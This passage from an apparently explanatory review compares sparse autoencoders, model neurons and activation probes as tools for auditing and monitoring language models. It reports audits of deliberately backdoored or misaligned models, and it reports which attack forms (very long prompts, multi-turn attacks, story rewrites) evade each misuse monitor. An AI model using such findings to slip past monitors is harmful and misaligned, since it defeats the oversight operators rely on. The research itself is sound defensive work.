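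In another dataset, the task was to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text. A latent that responded mainly to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A detector trained on these data could therefore have learned very little about writing style.

Ordinary methods could find both flaws too. A linear probe flagged mislabelled sentences in CoLA. For the other dataset, the researchers ran a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they thought of these checks only after the SAEs had revealed the flaws. The *Takeaways* post describes using SAEs as considerably easier, partly because the public website Neuronpedia already provides labels and examples for many latents. It also expresses doubt that the probe method would work if the flaw were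 only the second or third most important clue.

Peng and colleagues consider discovery the right test for SAEs. They give the example of a method for generating hypotheses about what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, select the latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful.

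In another example, researchers used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a model wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and they found a latent for "rabbit" active before the model began the second line. Nobody would have trained a probe for "rabbit" beforehand. Changing the latents confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept their argument and still think the most important problems involve known concepts. That is usually true for monitors, but for audits, SAEs' success at producing hypotheses matters more than their failures at detection. However, the main study compared an SAE with other methods, so it doesn't show whether an SAE with better scores would have produced better hypotheses.

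### SAEBench's comparison of designs

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because developers were judging new designs almost entirely by reconstruction and sparsity. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with three dictionary widths and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. They scored each SAE on eight measures: loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and unlearning.

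The unlearning test is the closest of the eight to a safety task. It identifies latents that are often active on dangerous biology text but rarely on Wikipedia, and forces them to negative values whenever they activate. With a good SAE, this makes the model worse at questions about dangerous biology but not at other questions. Gemma 2 2B performed well enough to make the test meaningful on only one of the available question sets. So SAEBench mostly shows whether reconstruction predicts other scores, not whether it predicts success on real tasks.

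Better scores often don't predict better results on real tasks. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs recovered the most loss, TopK SAEs came second, and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven. Yet Matryoshka SAEs were the best design on five of the eight measures, especially at L0 values between 40 and 200. The table shows these results alongside Chanin's later findings about each score.

| Score | Sparsity that worked best | Matryoshka best? | Chanin's audit |
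|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | High L0 | No | Reconstruction scores separate even similar SAEs |
| Automated interpretability | Low L0 | No | Usable for larger differences |
| Sparse probing | Moderate L0 | Yes | Usable, but the newer version is better |
| Absorption | High L0 | Yes | Not included |
| RAVEL | High L0 | Yes | Average is precise, causal part is noisy |
| SCR | Moderate L0 | Yes | Rejected |
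| TPP | High L0 | Yes | Rejected |
| Unlearning | No clear pattern reported | No | Not included |

No single sparsity level suits every purpose. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, but SAEs scored better on RAVEL and TPP at values above 400, where single latents tend to be harder to interpret. An auditor who reads latents might therefore want a different SAE from one who edits them, even for the same model. The researchers advise against combining the eight scores into one, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

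Width involved a similar trade-off. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR got worse for most designs but generally improved for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues think that wider dictionaries split concepts into narrower latents, and that Matryoshka SAEs resist this because they have to learn broad concepts as well as narrow ones. The researchers trained all widths on the same number of tokens, so the wider SAEs also used more compute.

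Karvonen and colleagues also tested two SAE designs at several points during training. Many scores had made most of their improvement by 50 million of the 500 million training tokens. This suggests that stopping early could save a lot of compute, but they warn that a small improvement in a score can reflect a major improvement in quality. Ghosh and colleagues found little overlap between the latents of briefly and fully trained SAEs, which is a good reason to take the warning seriously.

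### What survives without SCR and TPP

Chanin's rejection of SCR and TPP removes two of Matryoshka's five wins. It also removes the best evidence that Matryoshka SAEs get better at separating concepts as they get wider, since that improvement appeared mainly on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues had noted that Matryoshka had no advantage on SCR in Pythia-160M, and suggested that the small model represents the concepts less well, but a flaw in SCR now seems an equally plausible explanation.

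Matryoshka SAEs still win on sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption, but these wins aren't equally reliable. RAVEL's average score varies little between runs. Sparse probing scores in SAEBench fell within a narrow range, and Chanin found that rankings of similar SAEs using one latent tended to disagree with rankings using ten, with a correlation of −0.4. Nobody has audited absorption in the same way, but the differences in absorption scores were large, and Matryoshka SAEs also outperformed designs that reconstruct better on the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench*.

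SAEBench's main negative conclusion therefore holds. A developer can't assume that the SAE with better reconstruction will also separate concepts better. There is less support than there was in 2025 for its positive conclusion that Matryoshka is the design to choose, and Korznikov and colleagues found a contrary result on their own artificial data, which weakens it further.

### Interpretability scores and steering

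*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) is a direct test of whether a score predicts performance on a task. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an automated interpretability score and a steering score from AxBench's procedure. They then took every possible pair of SAEs and checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Ignoring ties, Kendall's rank correlation summarises the result:

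$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in agreement} - \text{pairs in disagreement}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). The more interpretable SAE was therefore better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Noise in both scores tends to weaken the measured correlation, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger, but a developer has to choose an SAE using the noisy scores.

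The link was much stronger among sparse SAEs.

| L0 | Correlation | Pairs in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| About 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| About 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| About 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first correlation is clearly different from zero. Even so, the interpretability score seems a poor basis for choosing a dense SAE for steering. The correlation also varied between designs, from 0.42 for JumpReLU to −0.20 for Gated SAEs.

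Steering worked much better with well-chosen latents. The researchers amplified one latent at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering only with latents that had a large effect raised the average score from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B, and at least doubled it in the other two models. They kept the best of several groups of latents for each SAE, which probably inflates the result a little. A developer with a mediocre SAE might still gain more from selecting its latents carefully than from switching to a better-scoring SAE.

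The paper also reports that the link with interpretability vanished after this selection, with a correlation of −0.07. But this figure compares interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain in steering score, not with its final score. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The first has the larger percentage gain, but the second still steers better. So interpretability could still predict how well an SAE steers after selection, even though it doesn't predict how much the SAE benefits from it.

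### Reconstruction scores and detection

The evidence for detection is more indirect. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs had generally improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, so if reconstruction mattered, they should have been better detectors. Detection did improve slightly with release date, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences between designs. With only eight designs, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Release date is also an imperfect substitute for reconstruction, since the newest design, Matryoshka, didn't reconstruct best.

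In their preliminary tests on Gemma 2 9B, SAEs with a higher L0 made better detectors, while widening the SAE made hardly any difference. Raising L0 and widening the SAE both usually reduce reconstruction error, so the same improvement in explained variance might help a detector or do nothing for it, depending on how the developer achieved it.

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* allows a cleaner comparison because it starts from an existing SAE and improves its reconstruction while keeping L0 almost the same. On eight detection tasks, classifiers that used the whole dictionary were 93.71% accurate with the improved SAE and 93.69% with the original. No task changed by more than 0.3 percentage points. The paper presents this only as a check that better reconstruction did no harm. The SAE was for Pythia-160M, and the test covered only familiar data. Accuracy was also already high, so the test could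 have missed a benefit in harder conditions.

Detection can also improve while interpretability scores fall. Smith and colleagues trained their SAEs further on chats, and in some versions they replaced some of the old latents with new ones. Those versions detected harmful intent better than the original SAEs but sometimes had lower interpretability scores. The researchers suggest that the new latents had too little training to become interpretable, while the old ones kept the average score up without helping with the task. The same mismatch can occur in a single latent. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, a latent identified Italian entries with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

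Studies of medical images link better reconstruction to more useful latents, but not consistently. In *MedSAE* (2025), SAEs that reconstructed better tended to have latents that matched diagnostic classes more closely, but making the SAEs too sparse made the latents less specific. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) includes a baseline with random weights, whose explained variance ranged from 0.587 to 0.915. That overlaps with the range for trained models, but the baseline's AUROC for recognising anatomy never exceeded 0.651, while the best SAEs for the trained models reached about 0.82 and 0.85. Of the two trained models, the one with the lower explained variance had the higher AUROC.

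## Ways to make the tool cheaper and what each one loses

Better reconstruction scores have often brought little benefit on real tasks, so a developer has good reason to look for savings before training the best SAEs. They can save a little by shrinking each SAE or training it for less time, and more by training fewer SAEs, reusing an existing one, or reading the model's own neurons without a trained dictionary.

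### What a full set costs

Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models, is a well-documented example of a full set of SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. In the two smaller models, the SAEs cover three places in every layer: the output of the attention heads (which move information between tokens), the output of the MLP (the block that contains the layer's neurons) and the residual stream. The project used more than 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Google DeepMind (2024) also reported that the project used about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B.

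Storing activations was a large part of the effort for Lieberum and colleagues, who saved about 20 pebibytes in total. Eight billion activations from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes. They kept the activations because storing them for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than running the language model again. A developer who knows the right settings in advance could train the SAE while the model runs, without storing any activations.

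*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as for the first release, and more than a trillion trained parameters.

Training a single SAE takes far less compute than training a full set. With 131,000 latents, Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips. Eight billion activations make about 1.95 million batches, so training would take roughly a day, not counting the time to produce the activations. Much of the compute for a full set therefore comes from the number of SAEs. Gemma Scope has about five sparsity levels at each place and width. A developer who trained only one would save about four-fifths of the SAE training,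 but couldn't check whether another sparsity level suited the job better.

### Smaller SAEs and shorter training

Running the SAE and the language model in a 16-bit format instead of a 32-bit one halves the memory needed for the weights. Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs with 32-bit numbers and found that running both in 16-bit made a negligible difference to the trade-off between sparsity and loss.

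Cutting latents and training tokens saves much more compute, because the compute needed to train a standard SAE is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens. Gemma Scope's SAEs range from about 16,000 latents trained on 4 billion tokens to about a million latents trained on 16 billion, so the widest took about 64 × 4 = 256 times as much compute as the narrowest.

The narrow SAEs reconstruct less accurately at the same sparsity, and the latents they lose are mostly ones that are rarely active. When Lieberum and colleagues widened the dictionary from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, most of the latents in the wider SAEs were active less often. Some of these rare latents cover subjects that the narrow SAE misses, but others represent only parts of common concepts. Lieberum and colleagues considered it unclear whether the extra latents help on real tasks.

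Later evidence suggests that much of the extra width is wasted. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. They trained pairs on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed, and counted the latents that appeared in both. Making the dictionary about 32 times as wide, from 32,000 latents to a million, raised that count only from 9,800 to 22,000. A latent that doesn't reappear can still be meaningful, as the one for Supreme Court citations was, but an auditor can't count on a wide dictionary to contain it.

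Shorter training also affects rare content most. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears about 8,000 times when an SAE is trained on 8 billion tokens, but only about 50 times when it is trained on 50 million. Standard scores can miss the difference. For example, Ghosh and colleagues' SAE trained on 50 million tokens shared only 29% of its latents with one trained on 500 million.

Comparing only training tokens can overstate savings when a method also needs tokens for preprocessing. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares SAEs whose decoders were trained on about 50 million tokens with Gemma Scope SAEs trained on 4 to 16 billion, which is at least 80 times as many. But the method first rescales the activations using statistics from 500 million tokens. The language model has to process all of those tokens, so the saving in running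 the model is closer to 8 times at the low end.

The kind of training text matters as well as the amount. Among the kinds of text Lieberum and colleagues tested, their SAEs damaged the model's predictions least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect the SAEs did poorly on Europarl because the training text was mostly English. A developer whose users write in many languages could use a small token budget on a more varied mix of text.

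A Switch SAE can reduce compute without reducing the number of latents. It divides the dictionary among several small SAEs, called experts, and a router sends each activation to one of them. Suppose the dictionary has 65,536 latents split evenly among 16 experts, and each activation has 2,304 numbers. A standard encoder needs about 151 million multiplications per token, while the router and one expert together need about 9.5 million. The language model still has to produce the activations, so the total saving is smaller.

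Different experts may learn copies of the same latent, which leaves less room for other concepts. Routing could also create a new kind of miss. If the only latent for nerve agents belongs to one expert and the router sends a reworded request about them to a different expert, that latent can't activate.

Shabalin and Piotrowski started a transcoder's latents from the directions that the model's neurons respond to, instead of from random directions. Without any change to the transcoder's design, training reached the same loss sooner and left fewer latents that never activate. But the latents stayed close to their starting points, and 92% ended up similar to a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. An auditor who hopes to find concepts that no single neuron represents might therefore prefer a random start, even though training is slower.

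### Covering fewer layers

Lieberum and colleagues at Google trained SAEs for Gemma 2 27B on the residual stream in only three of the model's 46 layers. Each layer has three places where an SAE could be trained, so they covered three of 138 possible places, or about 2%.

How much is lost by training SAEs at only a few layers depends on where the model represents the concept. Smith and colleagues detected harmful intent most reliably at layer 20 of the 42 in Gemma 2 9B. Linear probes take so little compute that a developer with labelled examples can train one at every layer, find where it detects the concept best, and train a single SAE there. An auditor looking for unknown tendencies has no labels to guide that choice. Covering only a few layers also makes it hard to follow how the model builds up an answer from one layer to the next.

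Another option is to share one SAE among several layers, which leaves fewer dictionaries to store and label. This saves training compute only if the shared SAE is trained on fewer activations from each layer than separate SAEs would be. Lieberum and colleagues found that the size of activations can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites in the model, so the activations also need rescaling before training. Otherwise, the layers with the largest activations would dominate the training loss.

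In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues listed as an open question whether latents in neighbouring layers match. Shone and Dunlap (2026) have since found, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. That makes a shared dictionary more plausible, but it doesn't show that a shared SAE would preserve a concept that appears clearly in only one of its layers.

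### Reusing an SAE after fine-tuning

Developers usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further. If an SAE for the base model also works on the chat model, they don't have to pay to train a second one.

Lieberum and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B also work on the chat version, using 1,024 of the chat model's responses. Inserting the base-model SAEs increased the loss only slightly more than inserting SAEs trained on the chat model's own activations, but the base-model SAEs did less well on explained variance. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that further training mostly makes existing concepts stronger or weaker, but also adds some chat-specific ones that hardly affect the next token. An SAE that lacked those concepts would reconstruct less of the variance without doing much harm to the model's predictions.

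The comparison was also an easy test, because neither kind of SAE had been trained on the chat model's own answers. Lieberum and colleagues had trained the chat model's SAEs on ordinary documents formatted as user prompts, not on conversations. Both kinds could therefore have lacked the same chat-specific concepts.

Smith and colleagues' SAEs detected harmful intent better after training on real chat responses. Fine-tuning an existing SAE worked about as well as training a new one from scratch, so they recommend taking an SAE trained on ordinary text and fine-tuning it on a little chat data, which is cheaper. Adding the harmful requests from their detection task to the SAE's training data made no significant difference. So a developer who wants to catch one particular danger can't assume that adding a few examples of it to the training data will fix a reused SAE.

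Reuse is riskiest in an audit. If fine-tuning has given a model a hidden tendency, the reused tool may lack the latents an auditor needs to find it. Even then, the average loss could be almost unchanged, because the tendency rarely appears in ordinary text. Lieberum and colleagues left tests on longer conversations and targeted behaviours to future work.

### Using the model's own neurons

The largest saving is to train no dictionary. Each neuron in a modern MLP computes two numbers from the layer's input, a gate $g$ and a value $u$, and combines them into its activation:

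$$a = f(g)\,u$$

The function $f$ makes the activation $a$ small when the gate is strongly negative. The neuron then adds $a$ times its fixed output vector to the residual stream. Since $a$ can be positive or negative, a neuron can push the stream in either of two opposite directions, and researchers often treat these directions as separate units.

The model already computes its neurons' activations, so reading them takes almost no extra compute, but each neuron still needs a description. The layer of Gemma 3 4B that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied has 20,480 units if we count positive and negative activations separately, so a model with 34 such layers would have about 700,000. At the price Paulo and colleagues estimated for their detection test, checking that many descriptions would cost about $4,100, on top of the cost of writing them.

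Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for safety work, using models with public weights. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activated each one most strongly, an automated description of it, and a readout of its output vector from a tool called the J-lens. Neither method needed labelled examples of the behaviour they wanted to detect.

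The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who already has labels should therefore try a probe first. Neurons are more useful for a new danger that nobody has collected examples of.

For steering, Shone and Dunlap added a neuron's output vector to the model's activations, which worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons probably suit steering better than detection because a neuron can have the same effect on the output in unrelated contexts. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" to the output both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. That consistency helps with steering, but a password-cracking detector that relied on this neuron would also flag discussions of the Bible.

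Shone and Dunlap audited models that had been deliberately given a flaw. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task, or had picked up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They found neurons responsible for the trained behaviours and built auditing methods that could find the behaviours from the weights. This particularly helps with backdoors, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour in a test.

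Fine-tuning leaves every neuron in its place, so an auditor can directly compare the neurons in two versions of a model. This is harder with newly trained SAEs, because when two are trained separately, many latents in one have no counterpart in the other. But the test models had behaviours deliberately planted in them, and a tendency that develops during ordinary training may be harder to find.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models whose developers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, in a way that resembled a backdoor. A developer who looked only at the drop in test accuracy could release such a model believing the knowledge was gone.

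### Whether neurons are readable after all

This work is part of a wider challenge to the idea that neurons are too tangled to study. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that early researchers misread the evidence for superposition, because many apparently unrelated uses of a neuron grew out of one another. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the string "iy".

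Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of the units have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, but presents the argument as a working hypothesis. He also says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

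In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report more direct measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Like Cammarata, they work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A judge model given only a neuron's description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

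These results matter less for a monitor than they might seem to. Random text is an easy comparison. For example, the description "cybersecurity" would separate a request for malware from a recipe, but not from a news report about a breach. A 2.9% average increase in loss could also hide severe damage on rare subjects. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

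Shone and Dunlap respond to the problem of neurons having multiple meanings by arguing that a neuron rarely expresses two of them at the same time. In their companion post, they found such overlap in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But an alarm can still fail if the neuron responds to an attack at one time and to something harmless at another.

The comparison by Shabalin and Piotrowski shows both sides of the dispute. Across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they found many latents that were nearly copies of single neurons. In late layers these often accounted for more than half of all latent activity, so the expensive tool had partly rediscovered what was already in the model. They also kept only the strongest neurons on each token, usually about 50 or 64, and compared them with transcoders directly:

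| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | Neurons better, after some training |
| Reconstructing the MLP's output | Transcoders better |
| Sparse probing on 113 tasks | Neurons equal or better for all eight transcoders |
| Clear meaning at the strongest activations | About equal |
| Clear meaning across a wider range | Transcoders better |
| Rare two-word phrases | Transcoders much better |

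The first result required a small trained correction to the MLP's output. Without it, the selected neurons disrupted the model badly, and their reconstruction was worse than guessing the mean.

The last result is the most worrying for safety work. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the neuron or transcoder latent that best detected each one. The chosen neurons had an excellent mean AUROC of 0.988. But the text that most strongly activated each choice contained the right phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder latents and almost none of the neurons. The neurons had separated the test examples without representing the phrases. A developer who tested a neuron on a few hundred examples of a rare threat could wrongly conclude that it represents the threat, and would discover the mistake only by looking at what else activates the neuron.

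Newer models may narrow this gap. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B matched the phrases 20.1% of the time. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons but uses only some of them on each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt whether the model treats such phrases as separate concepts. This doubt matters for explaining the model, but an operator who needs an alarm for a rare phrase can use the transcoder's latent either way.

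Others think neurons need to be broken down further. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits each neuron's weights into several parts, called channels, and describes them separately. Simply listing the words most closely aligned with the weights is a poor substitute. On two layers of Gemma 2 2B, these lists scored 0.10 for faithfulness, while the paper's method scored 0.46 to 0.47.

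Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, raises a problem for both neurons and SAEs. Hewitt trained one steering vector that produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. Two other vectors each steered well for one task, but their sum steered for an unrelated one. Anyone who steers with a neuron's output vector should therefore test it at the strength they plan to use, together with any other changes they plan to make.

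### Savings and losses compared

Narrowing the dictionary, shortening training or using neurons mainly risks losing rare content. A reused base-model SAE can miss whatever fine-tuning has added, even if it is common in the chat model's conversations. Dropping layers can lose any concept that is clear only in those layers.

| Option | Saving | Measured loss | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers when running the SAE | Half the memory for weights | Negligible change in the model's loss | Effect on individual latents |
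| 16,000 latents instead of a million | Up to 256 times less training compute, with Gemma Scope's token counts | Worse reconstruction and fewer rarely active latents | How much the missing concepts matter in practice |
| 50 million training tokens instead of 500 million | 90% of the tokens | Only 29% of latents shared with the longer-trained SAE | Detection of rare dangers |
| Three layers of Gemma 2 27B, residual stream only | About 98% of the places | No figure | Concepts that are clearer elsewhere |
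| Base model's SAE on its chat version | The whole second SAE | Little extra loss on chat responses, but weaker detection of harmful intent than after chat training | Longer conversations and targeted behaviours |
| Neurons instead of a trained dictionary | All dictionary training | Usually worse detection than labelled classifiers, and almost no neurons that represent rare phrases | Human ratings and weak activations in the transcoder comparison |

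## Substituting a cheaper tool in live monitoring

In live monitoring, the compute-heavy tool is usually a second language model that reads every exchange, rather than an SAE. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer version of Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. It reports that the previous version added 23% to the compute and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited where that version could be used.

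Whether a probe that uses much less compute can replace the language model depends on how many attacks it misses at a false positive rate the operator can accept, and on whether it raises the alarm in time to stop an attack.

### How a probe checks a running model

The monitored model already computes the activations that a probe reads. The serving software copies each token's activation from one or more layers to the probe, and can hold the token back until the probe has scored it. If a score is too high, the software can stop the answer, block a command the model was about to run, or call in a reviewer.

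A separate language model used as a monitor has to process the whole text again with its own parameters. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe for Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, while Beam uses about 23 billion on each token, so the probe adds roughly one multiplication for every 66,000 that Beam already performs.

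A monitor still has to combine the scores for single tokens into a verdict on the whole exchange. Simple probes can fail badly at this step when the input is long.

### When prompts get longer

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, which they made by surrounding short requests with code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

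A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones. In a long prompt, the harmless tokens can outweigh the harmful ones in the average. For example, suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the cut-off is 0. If a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 200 harmful ones, the average is 0.2 and the probe raises an alarm. If the prompt has 900,000 tokens, the same 200 harmful ones leave the average at almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the attack.

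Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but causes false alarms on long harmless prompts. If every stretch of 1,000 harmless tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing a stray high score, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of setting off the alarm. Kramár and colleagues saw this happen with a probe that relied on the highest scores, which missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts. A larger version caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

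The probe selected for further experiments computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages, so one odd token has less influence. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts.

Language models can have trouble with long prompts too. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model prompted to act as a monitor, missed 55% of the long attacks, compared with 11% of the short ones. A developer who had tested only on short prompts would not have known about the higher miss rate.

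### Probes and prompted models on the same requests

The next table gives error rates for two prompted models and two probes. The "window probe" is the one the researchers selected.

| Prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Window probe | Averaging linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Short, resembling attacks | 14.1% | 25.5% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
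| Ordinary, long | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 8.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Long | 6.1% | 55.4% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Spread over several turns | 13.5% | 27.4% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 41.8% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as comparable to the Gemini classifiers. In their overall score, which gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, the window probe has an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe does better than Flash on long attacks and known jailbreaks but misses about twice as many attacks that unfold over several turns or are embedded in a story, so an operator who switched to the probe would change which attacks get missed.

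False alarms also matter at scale. On a million ordinary requests, the probe would flag about 7,000 and Flash about 3,000. The operator can raise the probe's cut-off, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. The prompted models give only a yes or no, so they have no cut-off to adjust, and the table can't show what each tool would catch at the same false positive rate.

Bigger monitor models didn't reliably catch more attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16% of the short attacks, nearly twice as many as Flash, though it raised fewer than half as many false alarms on harmless requests that resembled attacks.

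The probe's design affected its error much more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points. Picking the start that did best on validation data, instead of a typical one, lowered the overall error by 0.8 percentage points on average. Changing from the averaging linear probe to the best design, with typical starts for both, lowered the error from 6.4% to 2.5%. So a disappointing result from a linear probe isn't enough reason to use a language model instead.

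Cyberattacks are a hard test because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares Google's probes for cyberattacks with the ones Anthropic uses against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Google's probes read one middle layer and classify only the user's input, while Anthropic's read all the layers and classify the input and answer together. Anthropic's system did well against people trying to break it, but because the two systems cover different subjects, it is impossible to say how much of that was due to the design.

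### Finding the harmful step in a long session

A monitor that judges only the prompt can't catch a session that turns harmful halfway through. This is a particular risk with agents, which are models that run commands and use other software over many steps. Alfano and colleagues built their probe for such sessions. It carries a small running memory from token to token, so each score reflects what came earlier.

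They trained it on about 52,000 conversations divided into more than a million labelled chunks, each a single request, action or explanation. The test set had 6,282 sessions. For comparison, they prompted Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, to score each chunk after reading the conversation up to that point. They set each monitor's cut-offs so that it flagged at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set.

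| | Probe, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting | Probe, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 65.0% | 27.7% | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 1.6% | 0.9% | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 80.2% | 64.9% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 1.0% | 1.2% | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The comparison of 93.1% against 72.7% slightly overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks. The probe still did better when Alfano and colleagues compared the two monitors across the same range of false positive rates. For whole sessions, the two hardly differed at the 5% setting. An operator who sends flagged sessions to a reviewer could use either monitor at that setting, but one who wants to block single commands would gain much more from the probe. At the 1% setting, the probe was well ahead for both single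 chunks and whole sessions.

The labels explain much of why such a small probe can do better than a large language model. A language model produced them by working through a fixed series of policy questions, with several calls per chunk, whereas Kimi K3 had one call. The probe learned from the slower and more careful procedure. But the same procedure also labelled the test set, so the probe may have learned some of its mistakes and been scored as correct for repeating them.

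Results on other data were more mixed. On a set of single requests about cybersecurity, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. The probe had the higher AUROC, 0.962 against 0.948, but all three language models in the study did better than the probe at false positive rates below 10%. AUROC includes performance at false positive rates of 30% or 60%, which no operator would accept, so it is the wrong score for choosing a monitor.

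A cut-off set for 5% false alarms can give a different rate on different kinds of traffic. Among 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, the probe flagged 18 (0.6%) at that setting and Kimi K3 flagged one, though Kimi K3 judged whole sessions here. In the main test set, the probe flagged 6.9% of the harmless sessions from actual deployments and 2.5% of the harmless synthetic ones. An operator therefore has to measure the false alarm rate on the service's own traffic.

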